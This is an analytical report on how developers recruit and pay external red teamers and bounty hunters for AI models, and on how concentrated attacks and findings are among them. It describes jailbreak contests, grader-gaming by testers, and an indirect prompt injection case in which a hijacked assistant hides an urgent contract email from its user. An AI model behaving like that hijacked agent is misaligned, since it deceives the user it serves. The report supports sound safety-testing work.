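# Staffing and paying for external adversarial testing of deployed AI models

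## What external adversarial testing is and how testers are paid

In external adversarial testing, people outside an AI developer's staff try, with the developer's permission, to make a model or the product around it fail. These people, called testers here, may call themselves red teamers, bug hunters or security researchers. Some enter a contest for a few evenings, and others work for specialist firms under contract. In the programmes that publish figures, a few testers usually produce most of the attacks or collect most of the money. This concentration affects whom a developer should recruit, how it should pay them, and how much reassurance it can take from a month without reports.

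Paying outsiders to attack a model again after release is useful because the released product differs from the versions that earlier testers saw. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, note that testing after release covers the full production system, including the policy enforcement and misuse detection that earlier versions may lack. The drawback is that users already have access when testers find a flaw. Products also keep changing, so the results of any single round go out of date.

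Outside testers bring knowledge that staff lack, such as knowledge of medicine or regional politics, and they have less stake in a good result. They can also do damage with what they find. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) gives the usual commercial reasoning, which is that a reward gives them a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists a further use in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which is that authorised attacks on the live system show whether the company's monitoring detects them.

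### What counts as a failure

The most familiar failure is forbidden output, where the model answers a request that its rules require it to refuse. A jailbreak is a technique that produces such an answer. A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden requests, and Anthropic's programme pays only for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic judges them against a list of harmful biological questions that it shares with accepted testers.

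An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, can also fail by following the wrong person's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads while doing a task for someone else. In one test from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The hijacked assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user never learns that anything went wrong.

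There are also ordinary security flaws in the software around the model, such as a fault that shows one customer's data to another, and the model may play no part in these. In practice, security and safety problems are hard to separate. OpenAI runs a safety bounty alongside its older security bounty, and its staff move reports between the two (OpenAI, 2026).

### From software bounties to AI

A bug bounty, a practice that comes from software security, is a standing offer to pay for each valid finding, meaning a reported failure that the programme accepts as real, new and within its rules. Testers earn nothing for work that produces no valid finding. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) write in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that bounties are attractive because they give outsiders a legal way to report a flaw to the company responsible, when they might otherwise publish or sell it.

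Their report recommended that developers extend the practice to AI by piloting "bias and safety bounties", because outsiders had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems and no formal process for reporting them. It left open how to set payments by severity and how to avoid rewarding the wrong work, among other design questions. It noted that a developer might sensibly pay for a problem it cannot yet fix, because accurate documentation is valuable to users. It also noted that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance about a system.

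OpenAI, whose staff had helped write the proposal, opened a bounty on 11 April 2023. It offered $200 to $20,000 per finding, depending on severity, but only for security flaws (OpenAI, 2023). That day, SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted a statement that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Under a later copy of OpenAI's rules, testers report jailbreaks through a separate, unpaid form, though academic research may earn rewards in "very limited cases".

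Much of the industry has followed a similar policy. Google excluded jailbreaks when it began paying for reports of flaws in generative AI in October 2023, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports the same exclusion in the dedicated AI programme that followed. OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty pays for reports of hijacked agents but still excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. In August 2024, by contrast, Anthropic invited selected testers to look for universal jailbreaks.

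### Four ways to pay

A bounty is one way to pay for external adversarial testing. Payment arrangements differ mainly in whether the tester or the buyer bears the cost when a week of work finds nothing.

| Arrangement | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | Who may take part | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per task | The developer | Anyone the labour platform or vendor admits | The vendor or developer, mainly for completeness |
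| Pay per valid finding (bug bounty) | The tester | The public, or applicants the developer accepts | The developer, often with a platform's analysts |
| Prize competition | The tester | Usually anyone who registers | Automated judges, sometimes with appeal to people |
| Pay for time (retained testing) | The developer | People or firms the developer chooses | The developer, but the fee does not depend on the outcome |

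Crowdworkers are usually paid per task. They pick up short jobs online, such as one conversation in which they try to draw out a forbidden answer, and receive a set sum for each job they finish. Without a bonus for success, they have no financial reason to keep trying once the job counts as done. The terms of this work are hard to find. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosing how it treats and pays the people who generate its data, a much wider group than those who attack models.

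Testers working for a bounty have a strong incentive to keep trying, but they may earn nothing. Anthropic sets each reward at its sole discretion, using a sliding scale based on an internal grading rubric, up to a published maximum. Testers must apply to join, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get consent before publishing a jailbreak. Anthropic gives them free access to the model, so they risk losing only their time.

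In a prize competition, the sponsor divides a fixed sum by rank, speed or number of successes. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests of this sort, published a detailed prize breakdown for its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a month-long contest in spring 2025 funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute and three developers. Half of the $171,800, or $86,000, was set aside for leaderboards that reached down to the top 100 testers. Another $45,000 was to be shared in proportion to successes, and $25,800 was for the first person to defeat a given model on every target in a round. The rest was for newcomers and people who caught models refusing harmless requests. Attempts were judged automatically and immediately, and testers could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes.

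In a proportional pool, a tester's pay depends on how many successes other testers have, as well as on their own success against the model. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 successes share $15,000, so each earns $5; with 6,000 successes, each would earn $2.50. Such contests now recur, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of one Gray Swan competition between late 2025 and August 2026. The report also calls a three-week event with large prizes a "bug bounty", so a programme's label doesn't reliably indicate how it pays testers.

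Retained testing puts the risk of finding nothing back on the developer, which pays testers whatever the result. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its third-party assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on results. Most of that work happens before release, and assessors need OpenAI's approval to publish. Retaining testers also lets a developer choose what they cover. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A developer can pay a retained tester to search an area where there may be nothing to find and where someone paid only for findings might earn nothing.

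### The path of a report

Suppose a tester discovers that a company's AI agent will reveal a customer's address to a stranger, and reports it through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies. The report then goes through triage, a check of its validity, novelty and severity. AI-written reports have made triage more laborious. If the company buys HackerOne's triage service, an automated system reads the report first, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, according to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*. The system can forward the report for validation, ask the tester for more detail, close the report, or leave the decision to a human analyst.

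The analyst then tries to confirm the failure by following the tester's instructions. If that does not work, the analyst sends the report back with questions. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, the report closes automatically after more than 30 days in that state.

A flaw must also be new to earn a bounty. HackerOne counts a report as a duplicate if the company already knew about the flaw, and it can count different reports as duplicates if a single repair would resolve them all. The platform's *Post-Submission Guide* restricts rewards to flaws that are in scope, reproducible and previously unknown, so whoever reports the leaking address second earns no bounty. That tester gains 2 reputation points if the company resolves the original report, while the first tester gains 7. A tester loses 5 points for a report with no valid, reproducible issue and 10 for spam.

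The analyst summarises each report that passes review and suggests a severity rating, using a standard scoring system for software flaws, and an award from the programme's price table. The company makes the final decision on both. Programmes vary, but the company typically pays after it has confirmed and repaired the flaw, long after the tester did the work.

### Why model failures are harder to judge

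That procedure suits a flaw that is either present or absent, but a language model can give different answers to the same input. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, report that Google's triage staff sometimes cannot reproduce a failure even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. They then cannot tell whether the report is wrong, whether they are making a mistake, or whether the failure happens about once in a hundred tries.

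If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, an analyst who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in half of runs, five tries give a 97% chance. OpenAI's 2026 programme accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps the cost of triage down, but it excludes rarer failures that an attacker who keeps trying could still exploit.

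Harm is also a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide where the line falls. Anthropic's rubric grades how detailed and accurate the forbidden answers are, and OpenAI rules out jailbreaks that yield only rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, software could check mechanically whether an agent had taken the harmful action, but a second automated judge scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10. The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Hijacked agents are easier to judge than forbidden answers because there is often an action to look for.

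The most serious problem is repair. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw and confirm that it is gone, but Brown and Jaycox suggest that any given model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, which may never be fully mitigated. They also found it hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same, which Google must do to apply its rule of rewarding only the first reporter. Google therefore planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, in effect paying for their time because it could not price their findings. With jailbreaks out of scope, about one in six of the first 140 or so AI reports led to a fix, similar to the rate across Google's wider reward programme.

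This affects the counts as well as the payments. Gray Swan's 2025 contest credited a tester with one success per model and target behaviour, however many ways the tester found. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and behaviour. A tester who reworded one successful attack ten times could therefore add ten to Dziemian and colleagues' count but only one to Gray Swan's. Comparing programmes requires first checking what each one counted.

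### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a small share of testers accounts for a large share of the attempts, the valid findings or the pay. Take ten testers with 100 valid findings between them:

| Tester, by rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 60 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running share | 60% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

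The simplest measure of concentration is the top share. Here the top tester has 60% and the top three have 85%. The cumulative curve plots the running share against the number of testers. It climbs steeply and then flattens when concentration is high, and it would be a straight line if ten testers had equal shares.

The effective number of contributors reduces the whole distribution to one figure. Square each tester's share, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

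1 / (0.60² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.04² + 0.02² + 0.02² + 0.01² + 0.01² + 0²) = 1 / 0.3976 ≈ 2.5

The programme has ten registered testers, but its findings are as concentrated as if two or three testers had produced them all in equal shares. Unlike percentages, this effective number of testers doesn't change when people register and find nothing. If 90 such people joined, the top 1% of testers would account for the 60% of findings that the top 10% did before, but the effective number would still be 2.5.

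No measure of concentration separates skill from luck. If 100 equally able testers produce 20 valid findings, at least 80 will have none, and the top fifth will account for all the findings. In small programmes, findings will look concentrated among a few testers whatever the testers' abilities.

The result also depends on which quantity goes into the formula. Attempts and successes can have quite different concentrations, because the people who try most may not succeed most. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and achieved 8,648 successes, an attack success rate (successes divided by attempts) of about 3.2%.

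Pay can diverge further, because it depends on the payment arrangement. If the ten testers in the example all receive the same fee for their time, the effective number for pay is 10. It falls to 2.5 if they are paid a flat rate per finding, and to 1 if the winner receives a single prize. Payout minimums also affect who gets paid. Gray Swan's 2025 contest paid only testers who had earned at least $100 and carried smaller sums over to later competitions, so some testers with successful attacks could have gone unpaid that spring.

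## Who produced the attacks in published language-model tests

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is the first detailed record of who attacks a language model, and how much. The 324 crowdworkers Anthropic hired for the study produced 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people produced about 80% of the total. Workers earned the same whether or not an attack succeeded, with no prize or bounty, so the concentration came from how much work each person chose to take on.

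### Crowdworkers on piece rates

Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. The assistant offered two replies at every turn, and the worker picked the more harmful one. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The 307 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The other 17 were recruited through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and earned $20 an hour.

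The prolific group, about 50 people, averaged about 620 attacks each. At the piece rates, each member would have earned roughly $940 to $1,180, and at two sets an hour the work would have taken about 60 hours. The remaining 274 people averaged 28 attacks each, which would have earned them $40 to $55 for less than three hours of work.

These shares give an approximate effective number of contributors. Suppose that everyone in the prolific group contributed equally, and that everyone outside it did too:

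1 / (0.80² / 50 + 0.20² / 274) = 1 / 0.01295 ≈ 77

The 324 people's attacks were therefore about as concentrated as if 77 people had each made the same number. The true number must be lower, because any inequality among the 50 would reduce it.

Ganguli and colleagues also asked whether some workers were better than others, as well as busier. They scored each conversation with an automated grader that rated how harmful the assistant's worst reply was, then fitted a random-intercept model, which splits each score into parts:

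score = AI model attacked + harmfulness of the worker's stated aim + recruitment site + the worker's own effect + chance

Each worker's effect measures how far their attacks score above or below what the other terms predict. When someone has made only a few attacks, the method pulls the estimate towards the average, so that a few lucky conversations don't make them look like an expert. Some workers still came out as particularly effective and others as ineffective. The automated score matters because people disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks alongside the original workers, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

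Some workers submitted many attacks of limited use by writing one request with blanks in it and resubmitting it with different words in the blanks. Mechanical Turk workers earned $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation regardless of quality, so reusing a template raised their hourly earnings. Specialists in online safety had advised Anthropic to pay for time instead of setting quotas, mainly to reduce stress. Anthropic did this for the people who reviewed the attacks, paying them at least $20 an hour.

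### Public competitions

In a competition, pay depends on success, and participants can quit at any time without penalty. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Participants averaged about 900 attempts and 31 successes each, but these totals do not show how unequal their contributions were.

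Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the top 50 of 464 participants in Gray Swan's later contest on indirect prompt injection made about 88% of attempts and about the same share of submissions and successes. If the same 50 people led on every count, they averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other 414 averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes. The calculation used for the 2022 data gives an effective number of at most 64 participants for this contest.

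Attack ideas came from even fewer people. Among the successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical text that worked in at least three scenarios. The four families that worked in the most scenarios each had a different sole author. The largest family had 63 attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Nine people contributed to the fifth family, which worked in only three scenarios.

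A contest's rules can limit this kind of concentration. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report on a ten-day event that HackerOne ran in September 2025 with Hack The Box, a security training company. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 actively took part. About 98% of these active players solved the introductory challenge, and about 34% solved the last of the 11. No player could have more than 11 successes. Even the most uneven split possible among the roughly 213 people who solved at least one challenge would give an effective number of about 65, and the real figure was presumably higher. However, a capped contest collects fewer attacks from its best players.

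### Anthropic's two jailbreak trials

Anthropic has also tested classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) received 800 applications for the first trial in *Constitutional Classifiers* and invited 405 people. They counted as active the 183 who sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak that got the chatbot to answer ten forbidden questions.

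None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's two-month test found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, mostly because rewards rose with the number of questions participants got the model to answer. Nearly $3,000 of the total went to people who completed a survey. HackerOne received 113 reports, so at least 70 participants sent none.

The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is conservative. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short time slots and counted the slots in which each person had sent a query. They chose the slot length that produced totals closest to the hours reported by 69 survey respondents. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high if respondents exaggerated their hours.

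The second trial had eight questions and was open to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody completed all eight in the first five days, and four participants did so in the last two days. One had a universal jailbreak, and another came close. Anthropic had offered prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for being first, and added money so that all four were paid. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that four teams shared $55,000.

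Both accounts list 339 participants, and Anthropic estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours. According to a footnote in the company's post, this counts only people who answered at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried the system and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. About 1 in 85 participants won, or about 1 in 3,500 of everyone who tried the system.

### What average pay hides

Dividing the money by the people gives some odd results.

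| Test | People counted | Total paid | Average per person | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdwork, 2022 | 324 | At least $60,000 | At least $185 | At least $15 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | About $86 | Unknown |
| Gray Swan, published 2026 | 464 | $40,000 | About $86 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first jailbreak trial | 183 | $95,000 | About $520 | About $20 |
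| Anthropic, second jailbreak trial | 339 | $55,000 | About $160 | About $15 |
| The same, counting everyone who tried | 13,960 | $55,000 | About $4 | At most $5.50 |

The two Gray Swan contests both averaged about $86 a person, but hardly anyone can have received close to that amount. The 2025 contest had a $100 payout minimum, so nobody could have been paid $86. If the 2026 pool had been divided by each person's share of successes, the top 50 would have received about $700 each and everyone else about $12.

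A contest can also reward shorter attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a $20,000 contest to test defences against prompt injection. Each success scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the competitor had submitted, so competitors went back to attacks that already worked and shortened them.

Anthropic offered rewards in the thousands of dollars in its jailbreak trials, yet average hourly pay was about what the 2022 crowdworkers earned. The average for the first trial was between $13 and $29 an hour, a range that reflects uncertainty about the hours worked. Pay was less evenly distributed in the trials than among the crowdworkers. A crowdworker who put in ten hours could count on roughly $150 or more, while 335 of the 339 people in the second trial received nothing.

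These averages also leave out engineering time and computing. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that including them brought the cost of the 2022 dataset to at least ten times what the workers received.

### Time, skill, luck and copying

A person might lead the table by working more hours, being more skilled, being lucky, or reusing one attack on many targets. A developer needs to know which before choosing a response, such as recruiting experts if the leaders have rare skills or paying for more hours if they are ordinary people with time to spare.

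In Anthropic's second trial, the 339 people who answered a question were 2.4% of those who tried, but they accounted for more than a third of both the chats and the hours. They averaged about 11 hours each, while the rest averaged less than half an hour. The extra hours could be a result of success as well as a cause, because people who answer one question are more likely to stay for the next.

Comparing shares of attempts with shares of successes is a better way to separate the effects of time spent and skill. The top 50 participants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues had about the same share of successes as of attempts. If these were the same 50 people, they succeeded in about 3.2% of their attempts, no better than everyone else, and led because they tried more often. Dziemian and colleagues instead think that "a small number of skilled participants" had a disproportionate influence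 on their results.

There are two reasons for caution. The top 50 by attempts and the top 50 by successes may be partly different people, and skilled testers may have picked harder targets. The success rate was 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, so an expert who attacked only Claude could finish with a lower rate than a beginner who attacked only Gemini. Separating skill from choice of target would require each person's success rate on each model.

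The 2022 data are better suited to the question because Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and had a score for each attack. Ganguli and colleagues could therefore separately measure how much each person did and how well they did, and they found large differences in both.

Another approach is to give every participant the same amount of time. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people each had a 45-minute session, though one stopped ten minutes early. Together they made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded. Nobody could dominate by working longer hours, so any remaining differences came from pace, skill or luck. Luck matters a lot in so short a session. With four attempts and the group's average chance of success, a person would succeed all four times in about 16% of sessions, and once or never in about 14%.

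At the average success rate in the 2026 competition, a participant who made 80 attempts had about an 8% chance of having no successes. One who made 4,800 attempts could expect about 150 successes, give or take a couple of dozen. Chance can explain why some casual participants had no successes, but it could not have given any of them 150.

When successes are very rare, who gets the credit again depends on luck. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later round of attacks on Anthropic's defences, in which about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours produced one serious vulnerability. It took 30 hours to find. The finder accounts for 100% of the findings, so the effective number of finders is one. If the underlying chance of success per attempt was one in 198,000, an identical round would produce none 37% of the time. A developer that hired only the finder for the next round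 would be relying on a single result.

A single attack can succeed many times with little change. Zou and colleagues tested one template in which only the harmful request changed. It worked on 58% of behaviours for one Google model, 50% and 45% for two others, and 33% for each of two models from Cohere and Meta. Across 44 behaviours, that is about 96 successes, three times what the average participant achieved in the whole contest. Because the contest credited one success per model and behaviour, participants could earn more credit by reusing an attack on a new target.

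Attacks that beat strong models are especially reusable. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 and found that they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A tester could therefore defeat the hardest model first and then easily defeat others with the same attack. The 2026 dataset is the only large one that links families of similar attacks to the people who wrote them. Ganguli and colleagues noticed template attacks but did not report how many, and total hours and prize money do not measure copying.

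### What concentration does to an attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is an estimate rather than a property of the model, and that it means little until researchers specify the attacks, the conditions and the standard of success. In a public contest, nobody specifies the mix of attacks in advance, so it depends on who joins and who stays. The 3.2% rate in the 2026 contest is mostly the success rate of about 50 people on the targets they chose.

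Judging errors also matter more when a few people produce many of the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail on 50% of attacks and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. If one prolific tester discovered what the judge gets wrong, that person could add hundreds of false successes to the count. Something close to this happened in Anthropic's first jailbreak trial, where Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best reports mostly exploited the grading system. Some testers obtained long, general answers that contained enough of the expected terms to score well.

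Even with perfect judging, a thousand attacks by one person contain less information than one attack each by a thousand people, because one person's attacks resemble each other. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a within-person correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if two attacks by the same person are no more alike in outcome than two attacks by different people, and 1 if all of a person's attacks turn out the same way. The number of independent attacks that would be equally informative is then

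N / (1 + (N/K − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of attacks and K is the effective number of contributors.

Assuming ρ = 0.05 for illustration, the 38,961 attacks in the 2022 data would provide as much information as about 5,600 independent ones if all 324 workers had contributed equally (K = 324, N/K ≈ 120). With the actual concentration, K is at most 77 and N/K at least about 505, so the attacks provide as much information as at most about 1,500 independent ones. Workers rated roughly 35% of their attacks as successful. The usual margin of error on that figure would be half a percentage point for 38,961 independent attacks and about two and a half points for 1,500.

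The formula also shows what more data would buy. As N grows, the result approaches K/ρ, which here is about 1,540. If the same people had made twice as many attacks in the same proportions, the total would have been worth fewer than 30 extra independent attacks. Doubling the effective number of contributors, with no increase in attacks, would nearly double the information. **For measuring a success rate, a developer gains more from new testers than from extra work by the current ones.**

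The same calculation applies to the 2026 contest. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates of 4.82% for agents that use tools and 3.13% for agents that operate a computer screen, with margins of 0.14 and about 0.18 points. Margins that narrow come from treating tens of thousands of attempts as independent. With ρ = 0.05 and an effective number of 64, both would widen to about a point and the two ranges would overlap. The difference between the rates is probably more certain than that overlap suggests, since many of the same people will have attacked both kinds of agent, but it is much less certain than the published margins imply.

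When a few people produce a large share of the attacks, rates and comparisons become less reliable, but individual findings still hold. If one person gets an agent to leak a medical record, the agent can leak medical records, however many attacks that person made.

### Checking whether a few people drive the result

Researchers who have each tester's records can check whether the success rate depends on a few people by resampling testers instead of attacks. For the 2022 data, a program would draw 324 times at random from the list of 324 workers, allowing repeats, and calculate the success rate across all the attacks by the workers drawn. It would repeat this several thousand times. Any given worker would be missing from about 37% of the samples and appear more than once in about 26%. If the success rate varies widely between samples, it depends on a few people.

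Resampling can understate the uncertainty when there are few people to draw from. Sharma and colleagues resampled survey respondents to estimate the hours in their first trial, then tested the method on respondents whose reported hours they already knew. They needed a nominal 99.9% range to capture the right answer 90% of the time.

A simpler check is to recalculate the failure rate without the top contributors. Suppose a model fails in 300 of 10,000 attempts, or 3%, and one tester made 2,000 of those attempts and caused 200 of the failures. Without that tester, the rate is 100 out of 8,000, or 1.25%. The lower rate describes what the other testers could do, while the higher one includes someone whose methods others could copy. If a developer publishes only one of these rates, readers can't tell whether a weakness is widespread or one person's discovery.

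The published results have held up reasonably well where researchers have checked them. The 2022 study mainly found that models trained on human ratings to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. Ganguli and colleagues repeated the analysis with the random-intercept model to account for workers who were prolific or unusually good or bad, and the pattern remained. Assigning workers to models at random also helped, because a skilled worker was as likely to face one model as another.

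Participants in the 2026 contest chose their own targets, which leaves more room for distortion in comparisons between models. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each person, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many people attacked it. They conclude that the differences between models are real, which seems right for large gaps such as 8.5% against 0.5%.

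Counting attackers is a weak test for smaller gaps between models, though. Two models can each have 150 attackers while the contest's best player focuses entirely on one of them. Dziemian and colleagues also report that successes against two models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, rose sharply around when participants discovered widely reusable templates. Since most of those template families were each written by one person, one person's discovery may have changed a model's score. Recalculating each model's rate without its top few attackers would show whether they account for the gaps.

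Statistical controls also can't make up for attacks that nobody tried. Anthropic had trained its 2022 models partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for harmful code among the 38,961 attacks in the dataset. Their coworkers, testing informally, found a successful kind of attack that was missing from the dataset.

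## Who finds the flaws in software bug bounties

Software companies have paid outsiders to report security flaws since 1995, when Netscape opened the first known bounty, so there are long records of who finds them. As in the AI tests, a few people find a large share of the flaws, and many contributors find only one. This also happens in projects that pay little or nothing, so bounties alone can't explain it.

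### How much the top contributors find

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) is an early comparison of the bounty programmes for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. It reports that over three years Google paid 501 bounties totalling about $580,000, while Mozilla paid 190 totalling about $570,000. The average bounty was therefore about $1,160 at Google and $3,000 at Mozilla. In both programmes, the typical recipient had received only one reward.

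Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, collected the names that 82 paying programmes had published by August 2015. After merging names that belonged to the same person, they counted 2,504 people. About 60% had earned a single bounty, while the top 500 had earned 64% of all bounties.

A small group of users also submitted most of the reports on HackerOne as a whole. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, collected the platform's public data in December 2018 and January 2019. HackerOne had more than 200,000 registered users at the time, but the top 100 had submitted 40,690 of almost 72,000 reports, and the top five alone had submitted almost 10%. If reports were split equally among the top five, and equally among the other 95, the effective number of contributors would be about 235. Inequality within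 either group would make it lower.

Walshe and Simpson cite Zhao, Grossklags and Liu's 2015 study of HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform where most reports earned no money. More than half of the contributors had submitted only one report, while the top 100 averaged 147. HackerOne's top 100 averaged about 406 by early 2019, but this may not show growth, because Walshe and Simpson don't say which platform the 147 came from.

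Reports are even more concentrated among a few people on Open Bug Bounty, a volunteer platform that does not itself pay for them. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) counted 158,794 website flaws reported by 703 people between 2015 and October 2017. The median contributor reported ten, and one person reported more than 23,000. Ruohonen and Allodi think automation explains much of the gap between contributors. Almost anyone can find one of these flaws by hand, but it takes more skill to write a scanner that searches thousands of sites.

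*Who are Vulnerability Reporters* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues) traced 4,756 flaws in four open-source projects to 2,193 people and organisations. In the Linux kernel, at most 2% of flaws came from reporters known to have received a bounty, compared with 22% to 33% in the programming language PHP. Flaw reports were still about as concentrated among the most prolific reporters in Linux as in PHP.

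| Data | Most productive contributors | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| 82 paying programmes, 2015 | Top 20% | 64% of bounties |
| HackerOne, early 2019 | 100 people | 57% of reports |
| Open Bug Bounty, 2015–2017 | One person of 703 | Over 14% of flaws |
| Mozilla, to January 2021 | Top 22% | 78% of flaws |
| Linux kernel, to January 2021 | Top 28% | 72% of flaws |
| PHP, to January 2021 | Top 30% | 70% of flaws |
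| Apache web server, to January 2021 | Top 41% | 59% of flaws |
| Anthropic crowdwork, 2022 | Top 15% | 80% of attacks |
| Gray Swan contest, published 2026 | Top 11% | 88% of attempts |

The two AI tests look more concentrated than most of the software data, partly because their totals include people who tried and failed, while the software studies count only people who found something. Including the unsuccessful participants makes the leaders a smaller percentage of the total. Mozilla's figure partly reflects paid employees, because its own staff found about a third of the flaws.

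*Productivity and patterns of activity in bug bounty programs* (Luna, Allodi and Cremonini, 2019) compared HackerOne with a closed Google programme for selected employees and concluded that broad comparisons can mislead, because both the people and the software differ. The software record does show that findings in this kind of work are normally concentrated among a few people, but it can't establish that they are more concentrated in AI testing.

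### Why testers move between programmes

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, offer an explanation for why most people find so little in any one programme. They used data from 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016 and numbered each tester's bounties within a programme in order, so that k = 1 is the first and k = 2 the second. They then estimated two quantities. P is how often testers reach bounty number k, and R is the average total a tester has earned by that point. Multiplying them gives the expected payoff U:

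P ∝ k^−1.85

R ∝ k^1.40

U = P × R ∝ k^−0.45

If all bounties were the same size, a tester's total reward, R, would grow in proportion to the number of bounties earned, k. It grows faster because later bounties are larger. On this curve, the tenth is about three and a half times the first. But so few testers get that far that the larger rewards don't make up for the lower chance of earning them.

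Across all programmes, a tester's total reward grows slightly more slowly, as k^1.24, but the chance of reaching rank k falls much more slowly, as k^−1.05. The expected payoff therefore rises, as k^0.19. The table sets each quantity to 1 at the first bounty.

| Bounty number | Chance of reaching it, one programme | Total reward by then, one programme | Expected payoff, one programme | Expected payoff, all programmes |
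|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.6 | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 25 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 66 | 0.26 | 1.77 |

A tester does better by finding a few flaws in one programme and then moving to another. Maillart and colleagues think this is because each person's skills and habits of mind help them find some flaws but not others. Once a tester has found the flaws that suit them, the next one there is much harder to find, while a new programme still has easy ones. The most successful testers do spread their work widely. Walshe and Simpson found that Bugcrowd's top ten had each contributed to 118 programmes on average.

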